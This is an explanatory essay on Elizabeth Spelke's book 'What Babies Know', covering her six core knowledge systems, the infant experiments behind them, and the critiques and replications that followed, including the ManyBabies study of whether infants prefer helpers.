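# Elizabeth Spelke's "What Babies Know" and its comparison of infants with machine learning

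## The book and how it finds out what infants know

Elizabeth Spelke's *What Babies Know* (2022) is about the human mind in its first year. Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that people begin life with at least six systems of knowledge, which she calls core knowledge and which many other animals share. She argues that learning a language then lets infants combine knowledge from these systems. Oxford University Press published the book as the first of two volumes. The planned second volume, *How Children Learn*, starts at about the first birthday.

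Spelke has studied infants since the 1970s. According to Harvard University's page on her, she held posts at Pennsylvania, Cornell and MIT, moved to Harvard in 2001, and won a National Academy of Sciences prize in 2014. She estimates that the book covers 50 years of research and took 20 years to write.

Spelke organises the book around two questions. What do infants know when their learning begins? And how do they then learn about the particular places, things, people and events they meet, and what makes that learning go so well? Before they start school, children learn a language, a workable common sense about the world and many of their culture's beliefs, mostly without anyone teaching them. Infants seem to learn both quickly and flexibly. Other animals learn some things very fast, but narrowly. A chick can't use the process by which it learns to recognise its mother to find its way home.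 Animals can also learn more flexibly that one arbitrary event signals another, as Pavlov's dogs did with the bell, but that takes many repetitions.

Spelke also contrasts infants with artificial intelligence. Most AI today runs on deep neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple connected units. Training on examples gradually changes the connections between these units. In her prologue, Spelke says only in general terms that infants need far less information than machines do, and she does not name deep neural networks.

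### Core knowledge and the plan of the book

Core knowledge, in Spelke's sense, lies between perception and belief. It works automatically, from very early on and outside awareness, as perception does, but like belief it represents abstract properties that no sense organ picks up directly, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched. It can also contradict what people believe. Spelke's example is the core principle that a lifeless object changes its motion only when something touches it. Adults ignore this principle when they explain to a child how the earth goes round the sun.

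The six systems are:

- **Places:** the lasting layout of the ground and its boundaries, through which people and animals find their way.
- **Objects:** lifeless, solid bodies and how they move.
- **Number:** the approximate size of a set of things or events.
- **Forms:** the shapes and functions of living things that grow, plants above all.
- **Agents:** beings that move themselves and act to bring about changes in the world.
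- **Social beings:** beings that engage with one another, share experiences and form lasting bonds.

Spelke means less by these labels than readers might assume. In 1978 she described her first findings on infants and objects to a senior colleague, Henry Gleitman, who told her that her babies did not see objects and at best saw "schmobjects". She thinks he was right. Young infants know almost nothing about cups, chairs or cars, so readers can take her word "object" to mean "schmobject".

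The ten chapters run from the well established to the more speculative. Chapter 1 is about vision. Chapters 2 to 4 cover objects, places and number, the systems researchers have studied most. In chapter 5, Spelke argues that the properties these systems share belong together. She then proposes three more systems, for forms in chapter 6, agents in chapter 7 and social beings in chapter 8. Chapter 9 covers what infants learn of their native language before they can speak it, and chapter 10 covers new concepts that she thinks appear between about 10 and 12 months, when infants start to combine core systems.

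### Gibson's visual cliff

Spelke starts with vision because the methods for studying infants' knowledge came from vision research. She focuses mainly on Eleanor Gibson, the experimental psychologist who supervised her doctorate. In the 1950s Gibson wanted to know whether animals and babies can see depth without having learned to, but she couldn't ask them what they saw.

Gibson invented the visual cliff, a raised platform with a drop on either side, which Spelke (2024) describes in *Précis of What Babies Know*, her article-length summary of the book. A textured surface lies one safe step down on one side and far below on the other. A sheet of glass, which the lighting makes invisible, covers both sides just below the level of the platform. The glass keeps the subjects safe and removes touch as a clue, since a foot or hand meets the same support on either side. Gibson put an animal on the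 platform, let it go where it liked, and noted which side it chose.

Every land-walking species she tested avoided the deep side and readily crossed onto the shallow one. The animals relied mainly on optic flow, the shifting of the image at the eye as an animal moves. Near surfaces move across the image faster than far ones.

To find out where the ability comes from, Gibson and her collaborators tested animals with little or no visual experience. Newborn goats began to move at once when placed on the ground, but not when placed on a small raised platform. Rats kept in the dark avoided the deep side on their first exposure to light, but cats kept in the dark walked onto both sides equally for their first few days in the light and began to avoid the drop only as their vision improved. Crawling human infants typically refused to cross the deep side, even when a parent called to them and tapped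 on the glass to show that it would hold.

The human result is the weakest of these as evidence about origins, because a baby old enough to crawl has been looking at the world for months. The stronger evidence comes from controlled rearing, which means raising an animal without a certain kind of experience to see what it can do without it. The rats are the clearest case. The cats are harder to interpret, since a few days of light evidently helped their vision, but they rule out the obvious explanation that the animals learned to avoid the drop from the consequences of their steps. Every step the cats had taken on the deep side had been safe, so the consequences would have taught them to ignore the drop.

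Gibson later revised part of her conclusion. In *What we don't know about what babies know* (2024), Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler, who were also her doctoral students, report that by the 2000s she believed infants learn to avoid a precipice. They argue that an infant must not only see a drop but also work out what its own body can manage on the ground ahead. Because that changes from moment to moment, the infant has to keep exploring. Novice walkers will inspect the edge of a real drop-off and then walk straight over it, into the arms of a researcher. This is a limited objection to Spelke, who relies on the cliff as evidence of sensitivity to depth, which Adolph and Schmuckler allow may be present at birth or soon after.

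### The looking-time method

Most of the evidence in the book comes from the looking-time method, which relies on infants' tendency to look longer when something changes in an informative way. Researchers can use it even in the first few months, when infants cannot yet reach for things, crawl or walk.

In a typical experiment, an infant sits in a car seat or on a parent's lap in front of a display. In the first phase, called habituation, the experimenter shows one event repeatedly, timing how long the infant looks each time, until the infant's interest declines. The experimenter then times how long the infant looks at test events that differ from the original in different respects. If a group of infants looks longer at one test event than at another, the researchers infer that the infants took it to be the bigger change. Gibson used this procedure with 5-month-olds. After seeing a surface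 move rigidly, they looked longer when it began to deform than when it switched to another rigid motion, so they must have registered rigidity as something the two rigid motions had in common.

The same logic can apply across senses. One-month-olds who had sucked on a rigid or flexible nipple without seeing it later reacted when an object they could see changed between rigid and flexible motion.

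In one variant, preferential looking, two displays appear side by side and an observer who does not know what is on them judges which one the infant looks at more. The neuroscientist Richard Held used this method with stereo glasses and found that most infants begin to see depth from the difference between the two eyes' images when they are 10 to 20 weeks old. In the experiments on objects and agents that fill much of the book, researchers often compare how long infants look at a possible event and at an impossible or unlikely one. They take longer looking at the latter as a sign that the infant expected something else.

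### How much can looking times show?

Adolph and Schmuckler think that Spelke interprets limited behavioural evidence too richly. A standard study reduces an infant's behaviour to total looking time, leaving out where on the display the infant looked, facial expressions, pupil size, posture and glances at the parent. In an eye-tracking study they cite, infants watched a moving rod with its middle hidden. Those who had looked at the rod's visible parts went on to treat it as one object, while those who had looked at the background or the box in front of it did not. Total looking time would have missed this difference. They also point out that "surprise" in this literature means only longer looking, and that when researchers check infants' faces, they often find no surprise. The results hold for groups, not individual babies. In some versions of the method, researchers count a preference for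 either the new or the familiar as evidence that infants can tell two things apart, so it can be hard to say what a given preference means.

Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, rejects the description of looking as lean, since infants explore by looking before they can do much else, and what they already know guides their looking. She adds that her conclusions do not depend on looking alone: studies of reaching corroborate the findings on objects, and work on animals that can move about soon after birth or hatching supports many other findings. She describes infants' knowledge as abstract rather than rich, and so sparse that their object system fails to tell a toy duck from a shoe. She also argues that the same complaint applies to studies of infants' movement: decades of watching babies tumble down slopes have not settled whether they misjudge the slope, lack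 the skill to get down it, or just enjoy trying.

Spelke's appeal to other measures is the strongest part of this reply. Where reaching, looking and the behaviour of newly hatched chicks agree, the weakness of any one measure matters much less. The worry about novelty and familiarity is harder to dismiss, and she does not address it in her direct answer to Adolph and Schmuckler. Habituation helps somewhat, because an infant who has grown bored with an event should prefer a new one, but not every study in the field uses habituation.

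Spelke raises another difficulty in a note to the summary. Experiments on whether infants expect objects to move continuously, without vanishing in one place and reappearing in another, sometimes fail to replicate when the infants watch video. Most of the original studies used real objects on a stage. She suspects that video itself causes the failures, because editing breaks the continuity of motion, television cuts between camera angles, and people in video calls suddenly appear and vanish. This is reasonable, but she acknowledges that it is only a guess so far. The problem matters more now because infant research partly moved online during the pandemic; Spelke's acknowledgements thank families who took part over Zoom.

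### What Spelke means by "innate"

In the prologue Spelke calls a system innate if it is present and functioning at an infant's first informative encounters with the things it represents. The definition does not depend on genes or on how the system arose. She had also defined innateness in terms of perceptual encounters, but conceded that this was inadequate after criticism from Schulz, a commentator on her summary. Her corrected version refers to the infant's first *effective informational* encounter. She now also counts a system as learned if the learner's informational encounters with things in its domain have shaped it. The change allows for learning from books, television or what other people say, and for innate knowledge of things that the infant had met before but could get no usable information from.

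Gibson's cats show why the word "effective" is useful. If the cats' eyes were not yet working properly in their first days of light, those days do not count, and their later avoidance of the drop can still be innate. But a researcher who sets aside early failures as ineffective encounters needs some independent evidence that those encounters were ineffective.

Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object to the whole approach. They argue that every trait of an organism, including cognitive ones, emerges from a long interaction between genes and surroundings that starts at conception, and they count anything that affects the developing embryo as experience. They consider it worthwhile to find an ability at birth, but say this does not explain how the ability developed or make it more fundamental than one that appears later. In their view, calling an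 ability "core" discourages people from investigating how it developed. They also find controlled rearing unconvincing, because raising a fish without a particular experience can show only that this experience is probably not directly involved. And much of the human evidence comes from infants who are months old and have had plenty of time to learn.

Spelke replies that her critics' definition of learning, any functional change that results from experience, is too broad to be useful. A concussion from a fall can change how a mind functions, but it isn't learned. The critics also want researchers to treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until an experiment has ruled it out. Spelke argues that no experiment could meet that standard, because an animal with no stimulation at all would have no heartbeat, and that good experiments test a hypothesis against reasonable alternatives.

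Spelke does discuss development before birth, as Moore and Lewkowicz acknowledge. She draws on recent imaging of fetal mice, in which waves of activity start in the retina before the animal has seen anything and resemble the optic flow that will later guide its walking. She suggests that such activity might build or sharpen depth perception in advance, and speculates that something similar prepares newborns for objects. She does not count this as learning, because the mouse has not yet encountered any surfaces, while Moore and Lewkowicz count it as experience like any other. Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, and both sides could run the same experiments. The point about older infants is not just about definitions, however. Nobody can raise a human baby in the dark, so the case for innateness in people has to rely on newborns, who can do very little, and on other species.

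### Reception

The largest response appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints an article together with comments from other researchers and the author's reply. In 2024 it published 25 commentaries on the book. By Spelke's count, only three found her claims too strong, while many argued for more inborn structure than she does and nine argued for additional core systems. *Mind & Language* had already published reviews of the book, and Spelke replied to them in 2023. *SPELKE, E. S. What Babies Know* (Magalhães, 2025) is a review in Portuguese, posted in March 2025 as part of a Brazilian journal's 2024 volume. East China Normal University Press published a Chinese translation by Hu Qingfen and others in September 2026, and on 20 November The Beijing News (新京报) printed part of the prologue with a short introduction for general readers.

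## Objects, places and number as the clearest cases

In her chapters on objects, places and number, Spelke relies on failures as much as successes. Each system has signature limits, characteristic failures that recur across ages and species. If toddlers and rats make the same odd mistake, they may well share the system behind it.

### Objects

The object system represents solid, connected bodies that continue to exist when out of sight and move along unbroken paths. Objects are usually partly hidden behind other things, but adults still see them as complete. Spelke began with the narrower question of whether infants do too.

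Philip Kellman and Spelke showed 4-month-olds a straight rod with its middle hidden behind a block. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either one long rod or two short rods with a gap between them. The infants looked equally long at both, as if they had made no assumption about whether the rod continued behind the block. They responded the same way to triangles, spheres and cubes.

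But when the visible ends of the rod moved back and forth together, the infants did take it to be one object. To find out which kind of motion mattered, Kellman and Spelke sat infants in a moving chair, so that a stationary rod shifted across the infant's view or a moving rod stayed in the middle of it. Infants saw a connected rod whenever the rod itself moved, but not when only its image moved across their view. So they were using the rod's motion through space, which they had to work out from what reached their eyes. Newborns also see a partly hidden rod as complete, but only if it moves in rapid jumps. Spelke takes this as a sign that they rely on the superior colliculus, a structure beneath the brain's cortex.

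Fei Xu and Susan Carey found the best-known limit of the system. In their study, 10-month-olds watched a toy duck come out from one side of a large screen and go back behind it, then a child's shoe do the same on the other side. The two were never in view together. When the researchers removed the screen, the infants saw either both objects or only one. Adults would expect two, but looking times gave no evidence that the infants did.

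The infants had noticed that the duck and the shoe were different, since they looked longer while the two alternated than while two identical shoes did. They could also work out from movement that there were two objects. When the objects appeared from behind two separate screens with a visible gap between them, infants looked longer if only one object turned up at the end. So they keep track of how many objects there are by following paths through space, not by what the objects look like or are for. Trinity College Dublin's *I see a rubber duck* (2026) adds to the evidence that eyesight is not the problem. Scans of 130 two-month-olds showed that their brain activity already differed between categories of pictures, such as cat, bird and rubber duck.

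### Places

The place system represents the distances and directions of the surfaces that surround an animal. The decisive experiments test what animals do after being disoriented. Ken Cheng and Randy Gallistel let rats see where food was in a rectangular room, disoriented them, and watched where they searched.

Suppose the food is in a corner with a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right. A rectangular room has two such corners, diagonally opposite each other, and an animal that knows only the room's shape cannot tell them apart. One white wall in an otherwise black room would distinguish them, as would a smell near the food. The rats ignored both cues and searched by the shape of the room.

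Linda Hermer and Spelke tried the task with 18-month-old children to learn why people navigate so much more flexibly than rats. Like the rats, disoriented toddlers ignored brightly coloured walls and attractive toys, although they used such landmarks when they had kept their bearings. In one version, the experimenters moved the boxes in the corners while the children's eyes were closed. Oriented children then went to the box that looked right, while disoriented children went to the place that fitted the shape of the room. Both groups did this on the first trial, before they could know whether they would lose their bearings, so both had presumably noticed what the boxes looked like.

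Later studies by Sang Ah Lee showed how specific this process is. Children could reorient in a square room when dots on the walls made it look slightly rectangular, but failed in a slightly rectangular room when the dots made it look square. Mice provide perhaps the clearest evidence of a separate system. Within a single trial, they used a landmark to tell which of two rooms they were in and then ignored it when working out which way they were facing.

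Human adults use the coloured wall and say so when asked. In a room without landmarks, many say they guessed, yet they search only the corners that fit the room's shape. This supports Spelke's claim that the system works outside awareness.

The human evidence has a gap, because infants cannot yet move around by themselves and the children in these studies were older than the book's cut-off of 12 months. Spelke considers controlled rearing of other animals the clearest evidence that the place system is innate. She argues that people share the system with fish, whose line separated from ours about 500 million years ago. She concedes to Duval, one of the commentators, that navigation by landmarks deserved more respect than the book gave it. Animals from ants to human adults use landmarks to correct their course, and Spelke does not know whether this ability depends on a core system or on general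 perception and memory.

### Number

The number system works on what infants hear as well as what they see. In *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers*, Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009) played newborns sequences of syllables and showed them pictures of objects, in sets of 4 to 18. The newborns looked longer at pictures that matched the sounds in number when the choice was between 4 and 12, but not when it was between 4 and 8.

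How hard it is for infants to tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them, not the size of the difference. Under these conditions, a ratio of 3:1 (12 and 4) is enough for newborns, but 2:1 (8 and 4) is not. By six months, infants manage 2:1. Telling 8 from 12 should be harder than telling 4 from 8 because the ratio is only 1.5:1, even though the difference is four in both cases. Feigenson (2011), in *Predicting sights from sounds*, found that 6-month-olds compare numbers across the senses about as precisely as they do within one sense, which suggests that the imprecision doesn't come from eyesight alone.

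Infants can also do rough arithmetic. If ten objects go behind a screen and five come out, infants look longer when the screen rises to reveal ten than when it reveals five.

Very small numbers are an exception. Coubart, Streri and colleagues (2015) point out in *Crossmodal Discrimination of 2 vs. 4 Objects across Touch and Vision* that infants in several studies could not tell 2 from 4 or 3 from 6, although both ratios are 2:1. The usual explanation is that infants use the object system to track up to about three objects individually, which interferes with seeing them as a group. Later studies found that infants can make these distinctions in some situations.

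Brain recordings support this explanation. Hyde and Spelke (2010) found that infants' brains, much like adults', respond differently to small and large numbers. With one to three dots, the response grew with the number of dots, but a change in number had no further effect. With 8 to 24 dots, the response stayed the same size until the number changed. Hyde and Justin Wood then showed adults one to three dots in a way that kept them from attending to each dot, and the large-number pattern appeared, which suggests that attention to individual objects suppresses the number system.

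Critics of this research have long asked whether infants respond to number at all, because twelve sounds usually last longer than four and twelve dots usually cover more of a screen. *Spontaneous supra-modal encoding of number in the infant brain* (Gennari et al., 2023) addressed this more directly than earlier studies had. As Spelke describes the study, the researchers placed 256 sensors on the scalps of 3-month-olds and played them sequences of 4 or 12 tones while they rested or slept. The tones varied in length, pitch and timbre, and the sequences varied in total duration. The researchers trained a program called a decoder to tell from the brain signals which number the infant had heard, and chose the training examples so that it could succeed only by ignoring these other differences.

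The decoder worked on new recordings. Without further training, it also worked when the same infants, now awake, looked at still pictures. The recordings carried separate signals for the duration of the tones and of the whole sequence, so infants seem to register both duration and number without confusing them. Earlier, *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants* (Izard, Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene, 2008) found different patterns of brain activity in 3-month-olds when a set changed in number and when it changed in the kind of object it contained.

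The evidence from newborns is thinner. *Newborn infants show neural sensitivity to changes in auditorily presented numerical information*, a recent preprint, fairly criticizes the case for innateness for relying largely on infants of six months or older and on studies with little statistical power. In *Neural evidence for an abstract sense of number in humans at birth*, a 2026 preprint, researchers recorded brain activity in 21 babies no more than three days old. The response to a picture was weaker when the number of items in it matched the number of sounds the baby had just heard. This supports the 2009 result with a measure that does not depend on looking preferences, although the sample is again small.

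### Is the number system approximate?

Researchers usually call the core number system the "approximate number system", and Spelke did so in her summary, but she now considers the name misleading. In the book she describes infants' representations of number as approximate but takes no position on why they are imprecise. The core system might be exact, with errors coming from perception, memory or the planning of actions.

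Gennari's group found a hint of this. Their decoder could distinguish the brain's response after the third tone of a 12-tone sequence from its response after the seventh, but not from its response after the fifth. The first result suggests that infants update a running total as they listen. Spelke suggests the second might be because the infants had heard only sequences of 4 and 12 tones, which encouraged them to attend to large differences. But an approximate number system would produce the same results, because the ratio of seven to three (about 2.3:1) is larger than that of five to three (about 1.7:1). Spelke proposes testing sleeping infants with five tones against six.

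The answer also affects Spelke's broader claim that core systems stay the same throughout life. Numerical precision improves during the first year and again with schooling, which seems to conflict with that claim. The conflict disappears if the core number system is exact and only the systems around it improve. But then the ratio limit, the best-known signature of the number system, would not belong to the core system.

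### Do the shared properties belong together?

These three systems are all ancient, abstract, automatic and unconscious, and people's later beliefs don't alter them. In chapter 5, Spelke argues that these properties form a natural kind, a real grouping in nature, so any cognitive system with some of them probably has them all.

Spelke's argument begins with evolution. If rats, birds and fish have all inherited a system from a distant ancestor, it must work on land, in the air and under water. Only very general properties, such as distance and direction, apply in all of those settings. She calls this the "primordial blessing of abstraction". A system this general should also be useful to people of every age and culture, so it should last throughout life. To have kept working for hundreds of millions of years while newer parts of the brain evolved, it must be protected from interference by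 them. It should therefore switch on automatically when an animal attends to the right kind of thing, and be inaccessible to awareness.

The first step is the most convincing, though Spelke had to refine it after a comment from Schulz. She now says that a system that both arose in distant ancestors and survives in their distantly related descendants is more likely to be about plants than about coconuts. The last step is weaker because shielding a system from the rest of the brain is only one way to preserve it. A system could also survive because it was useful to newer systems that interacted with it freely.

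Even if every step holds, the argument only lets us infer the other properties from great age, not great age from the other properties. The whole numbers that children learn at school are abstract but neither ancient nor unconscious, so "some of these properties" cannot mean just any of them. Spelke also drew up her list from the same three systems she uses to show that the properties go together, and three is a small sample. The argument gives researchers who find an ancient, abstract system shared by distant species a good reason to look for the other properties on the list, but it can't replace the evidence on forms, agents and social beings.

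Kaicher and colleagues, another group of commentators, raise the opposite objection, that some abilities have most of the properties on the list but Spelke does not count them as core knowledge. One is categorical perception, hearing or seeing sharp boundaries between categories where the signal itself varies smoothly. It works automatically and unconsciously, but on many different kinds of things. Spelke replies that categorical perception makes perception more efficient but is not knowledge about any particular domain, and that a full account of the mind needs both it and core knowledge. The distinction seems reasonable, but it means that core knowledge is identified largely by its having a particular subject matter, and that the other properties matter less than chapter 5 suggests.

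### Is core knowledge a form of perception?

Spelke says her main aim in the book was to argue for a level of the mind between perception and thought. Brian Scholl, a psychologist at Yale, is not sure that this level exists. In *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge* (2024), he suggests that at least some core knowledge may simply be mid-level vision, the stage of seeing that organises an image into surfaces and objects and tracks the objects as they move or pass behind things.

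In 1988 Spelke thought that perception could not divide the world into objects, so infants must do it by thinking. Research on adults, including Scholl's, then showed that vision does divide the world this way, and she gave up that view. Scholl's evidence is that infants' knowledge and adults' vision fail in the same ways. For example, adults have trouble tracking things that do not hold together as they move, and infants lose track of quantity when they see a single cracker split in two.

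Scholl also answers three arguments from the book. Spelke says that core knowledge is abstract, but so is much of mid-level vision. She says that perception deals with visible surfaces and not the bodies they belong to, but adults seem to see the shape of an object under a cloth. She says that core knowledge outlasts the moment of perception, but the visual system can keep a record of an object through an interruption of at least eight seconds. Scholl admits that the match between core knowledge and mid-level vision is imperfect. Nobody has shown, for example, that vision by itself picks out acts of helping. Mid-level vision also seems largely unaffected by language, while the way people talk about objects can affect how infants track them.

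In reply, Spelke agrees that the parallels are striking and adds another, an area of the visual cortex that responds to openings such as doorways and helps people reorient. But she argues that an animal finding its way relies on lasting memories of places it cannot see, and that social understanding depends on bonds between people, which are also invisible. Both abilities involve the hippocampus, a part of the brain that researchers associate with memory and planning and rarely with perception.

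This answer works well for places but less well for objects. Mid-level vision could account for most of what infants showed in the rod and duck-and-shoe experiments, and Spelke writes in the book that "there is truth to this view". If Scholl is right about objects and Spelke is right about places, the two systems differ in kind, which would be difficult to reconcile with chapter 5.

Carey, who ran the duck-and-shoe study with Xu and is now Spelke's colleague at Harvard, reaches a conclusion close to Scholl's for a different reason. In *The role of language in transcending core knowledge* (2024), she argues that perception and thought differ in the format they use to represent the world. Perception uses an image-like format, which mirrors what it represents, as a map does. Thought can also use a sentence-like format, with separate symbols that combine by rules, including symbols for "not"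 and "all". Someone looking at an empty table sees no dog on it, but nothing in the image stands for "not". Carey thinks that core knowledge is image-like throughout. If she is right, it belongs with perception, and the mind has two kinds of system rather than Spelke's three.

Carey's best evidence comes from experiments in which infants listen to repeated syllables. After hearing sequences such as "pi pi pi" and "la la la", they notice that "du du mo" is different. They can do this with up to four syllables but fail with five or six. An infant who had grasped the rule "all the syllables are the same" should handle six as easily as three. Carey concludes that infants hold a short pattern in mind and have no symbol for "all" or "same".

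Spelke took no position on format in the book, but she rejects the sharp division. On the theories of vision she favours, perception already combines images with something like a language, because the brain generates the images from an internal model written in a kind of code. A rat planning a route also seems to combine the two, since it strings separate representations of places into one imagined journey. Spelke acknowledges that her reply depends on these theories being right. It also doesn't explain the syllable experiments.

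Spelke would draw the boundaries differently, because she says perception and belief change with experience and give rise to conscious experience, while core knowledge does neither. She also thinks core knowledge depends on structures beneath the cortex. That could be a decisive difference, but as far as she knows, nobody has recorded activity in those structures while infants or chicks do the relevant tasks.

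### Can experience revise core knowledge?

If core knowledge never changes, a few odd events should not shift it. Rongzhi Liu and Fei Xu (2024), in *Not all core knowledge systems are created equal*, report experiments in which such events seem to shift it. Adults and preschool children saw a few violations of a core principle, such as a ball going through a wall or a person repeatedly taking a roundabout path to a goal. They then became more likely to predict violations in new situations.

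People revised their expectations about objects less readily than their expectations about agents. They were less willing to extend the new rule to other objects, and some explained the evidence away by suggesting that the ball could have gone through a gap. But they readily accepted that a child "just likes to jump". Liu and Xu conclude that there are two sorts of core system. The systems for objects and number, and perhaps places, resemble perception, while those for agents and social beings, and perhaps forms, are closer to belief.

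Spelke replies that these experiments changed people's explicit beliefs but not their core knowledge. She compares the participants to mathematicians, who develop concepts such as spaces of many dimensions but, when reasoning about hard problems, still activate the same core systems that children do. Her point about the method is fair, since Liu and Xu asked people for predictions, which can reflect beliefs. But if every change counts as a change in belief, no result could show that core knowledge had changed.

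Liu and Xu suggest a way to test this. People who have learned that balls can pass through walls could make their predictions while doing a second task. If the old principle still influences them, they may go back to expecting the wall to stop the ball. On Spelke's account, the same should happen with agents, and distracted people should again expect the child to take the direct path. If they go back to the old principle for objects but not for agents, that would favour Liu and Xu.

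## Forms, agents, social beings and the part played by language

The evidence for Spelke's other three systems, which cover forms, agents and social beings, is thinner than the evidence for objects, places and number. Forms and social beings are also later additions. Magalhães points out that in 2007 Spelke had described only four systems, for objects, agents, number and space.

### Forms

The form system, which Spelke calls the least studied of the six, represents the shapes of things and what things with those shapes can do. She thinks it evolved for plants, which have distinctive branching shapes, because animals in every habitat need to know which plants will feed them and which will poison or scratch them. In groups that live close to nature, the system supports knowledge of botany and ecology. She suggests that children in industrialised societies redirect it to tools and other manufactured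 objects. This is a hypothesis about evolution, and babies who grow up surrounded by manufactured objects are not ideal subjects for testing it.

The place and form systems both involve geometry, but the place system represents distance and direction while the form system represents shape. Lin and Dillon, two commentators on the book, looked for both kinds of geometry in adults. They showed people two connected line segments and asked them to click where the next point should go. People told that the lines were the edges of an object completed the shape. Those told that the lines were a path continued the zigzag, as did those told only about abstract points and lines.

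This result fits poorly with the book's claim that language never expresses core knowledge. Spelke accepts that ordinary words seem to activate core knowledge, though perhaps only through the explicit concepts that people build on it.

### Agents

Infants seem to expect agents to act efficiently. Liu, Brooks and Spelke showed 3-month-olds a hand reaching over a barrier to an object, which lit up when touched. After the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. The infants then looked longer at the same roundabout reach, which was now unnecessary, than at a direct one. This effect disappeared when the object had changed without being touched, so the infants expected efficiency only from a hand that had made something happen. Infants this age cannot yet reach for things, so they had not learned this from their own reaching, though they may have learned it by watching other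 people.

By 10 months, infants can also work out how much someone values a goal. In another study, infants watched an agent work harder to reach one target than another. When both targets were then equally easy to reach, the infants looked longer if the agent chose the one it had worked less hard for, apparently because they had inferred that it preferred the other.

Spelke suggests that the agent system is a generative model, an internal model that simulates how things behave. It would predict what an agent with a certain goal will do and, run in reverse, infer what an agent wants from the efforts it makes. Researchers have since turned expectations like these into tests for computer models.

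The system contains very little that is specific to people. Newborns attend to a hen's movements as much as to a human's. Unlike older infants, three-month-olds do not assume that people reach for objects rather than places, but they learn either goal equally easily.

### Social beings

Very young infants look back at people who look at them, follow shifts in their gaze and copy some of their facial movements. In one study, 6-week-olds saw a man open his mouth or stick out his tongue. When he faced them without moving a day later, they tried to make the same movement, but they did not do so with a different person. Spelke acknowledges that this kind of evidence is hard to work with, because infants' imitation is slight and often delayed, only mouth movements have given reproducible results in newborns, and the behaviour disappears after a few months.

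She therefore relies mainly on studies in which infants watch others interact. Lindsey Powell and Heather Kosakowski showed 4-month-olds one character that imitated a third character and another that responded to it differently. The infants later looked longer at the imitator. They also expected imitators to approach the characters they had imitated. In a study by Annie Spokes, older infants watched animated adults comfort crying babies. The infants then expected two adults who had comforted the same baby to interact with each other, although they had never seen those adults do so.

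Ashley Thomas showed twelve-month-olds a video of their own parent imitating only one of two puppets. Then, with the parent gone, both puppets faced the infant and moved their mouths in time with a voice that came from between them and called the infant by name. The infants looked towards the puppet that their parent had imitated. When the adult in the video was another baby's parent, the infants had no such preference. In a variation, infants expected a puppet that had called them by name to respond when their own parent was in distress, but not when another baby's parent was.

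These clever experiments suggest that infants use one relationship to work out another. But the infants were 12 months old, at the very end of the period the book covers, so the results are weak evidence about what people are born with. The results from 4-month-olds are better evidence, although those infants had also spent months around other people.

### Why not both at once?

An adult who watches someone hand over a present sees one act that is both practical and friendly. Spelke thinks infants under about 10 months can see a person as an agent who acts on things or as a social being who shares experiences, but not as both at once. The systems for these two views compete for attention, as the object and number systems do.

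Spelke's evidence is that infants' social responses weaken when objects are involved. At 9 months, infants smile at people who imitate their aimless gestures but not at people who imitate what they do with objects. Before 10 months, they accept a toy from anyone, but at 10 months they accept one more readily from a person whose speech or singing suggests a familiar social partner.

Spelke cites an experiment in which two people turn to face each other, talk and then swap places. Ten-month-olds expect the two to face each other again, but younger infants do not. This supports her view that the agent system does not cover social acts. It's less clear why the social system does not help the younger infants, since the conversation involves no object that could distract them.

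Several commentators believe that even young infants understand when a person is sharing attention to an object with them. Young infants look longer when someone's gaze moves back and forth between them and an object. Spelke replies that hands and objects attract attention anyway, and that the brain-imaging evidence, which she finds stronger, may have a similar explanation.

### Do infants prefer helpers?

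This disagreement matters for the origins of morality. To recognise help, an infant has to see that someone is acting on the world for another's benefit, and Spelke denies that young infants can do this. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped a struggling climber up a hill over one who pushed it back down. In *Core morality?*, a 2023 review of the book for *Mind & Language*, Hamlin argues that young infants have a robust understanding of social goals.

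In the book, Spelke suggested that the infants might just be responding to imitation, because a helper who pushes a climber upwards also copies its movement. Hamlin has good evidence against this. In one of her experiments, infants preferred the character who pushed the climber upwards only if the climber's eyes had pointed to the top of the hill, which made its goal clear. In a study from Spelke's own laboratory, 8-month-olds preferred a helper even when it imitated less than the other character.

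Spelke now offers other explanations. Infants may see the helper as a more capable agent because it finishes what the climber could not, or they may like helpers without understanding what helping is. She also argues that moral judgement depends on intentions. Pushing someone up a hill is kind if you want them to reach the top, but not if you want them out of your way, and infants cannot easily distinguish these intentions using core knowledge. Hamlin counters that 8-month-olds preferred a character that tried and failed to help over one that tried and failed to hinder.

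It is now doubtful that infants in the hill experiment have any preference to explain. In January 2025, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, reported a replication in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Through the ManyBabies project, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants, of whom 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, were included in the analysis. Of these, 49.34% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ reliably from chance or from each other.

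A smaller study, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), had already failed to find a preference for helpers. It used animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of its 32 infants reached for the helper. The infants were 14 to 16 months old, and Spelke expects children to understand helping by that age. The failure therefore suggests a problem with the test, or a smaller effect than the original study found, and provides little evidence about when the understanding begins.

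Other versions of the test have found a preference for helpers. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) ran an online experiment in which eleven-month-olds saw puppets that either returned a dropped ball or took it away. The infants looked more at the helper. When each puppet acted out of character once, the results were mixed, and the preference disappeared if that act came first. Woo and colleagues say that the overall preference for helpful characters holds up when researchers pool the published studies, including those that failed to find it. However, one of the two analyses they cite dates from 2018, well before the large replication. The infants they tested were also older than 10 months, the age at which Spelke thinks the new concept appears, so the result fits both her account and Hamlin's.

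The large replication removes the best-known evidence against Spelke, but it does not show that she is right, because infants could understand helping without preferring helpers. Hamlin's experiments on goals and intentions are more relevant to the dispute, and they now need replications of the same size.

### What infants know of language by nine months

Spelke's explanation of how infants get beyond core knowledge depends on what they know of language before they can speak. Infants start learning their native language in the womb. Magalhães, whose review concentrates on the language chapter, reports that even newborns' cries tend to reflect the melody of that language. Infants notice their own names at about four and a half months and start to connect words with things at about six, but they do not confidently understand common words until about 14 months.

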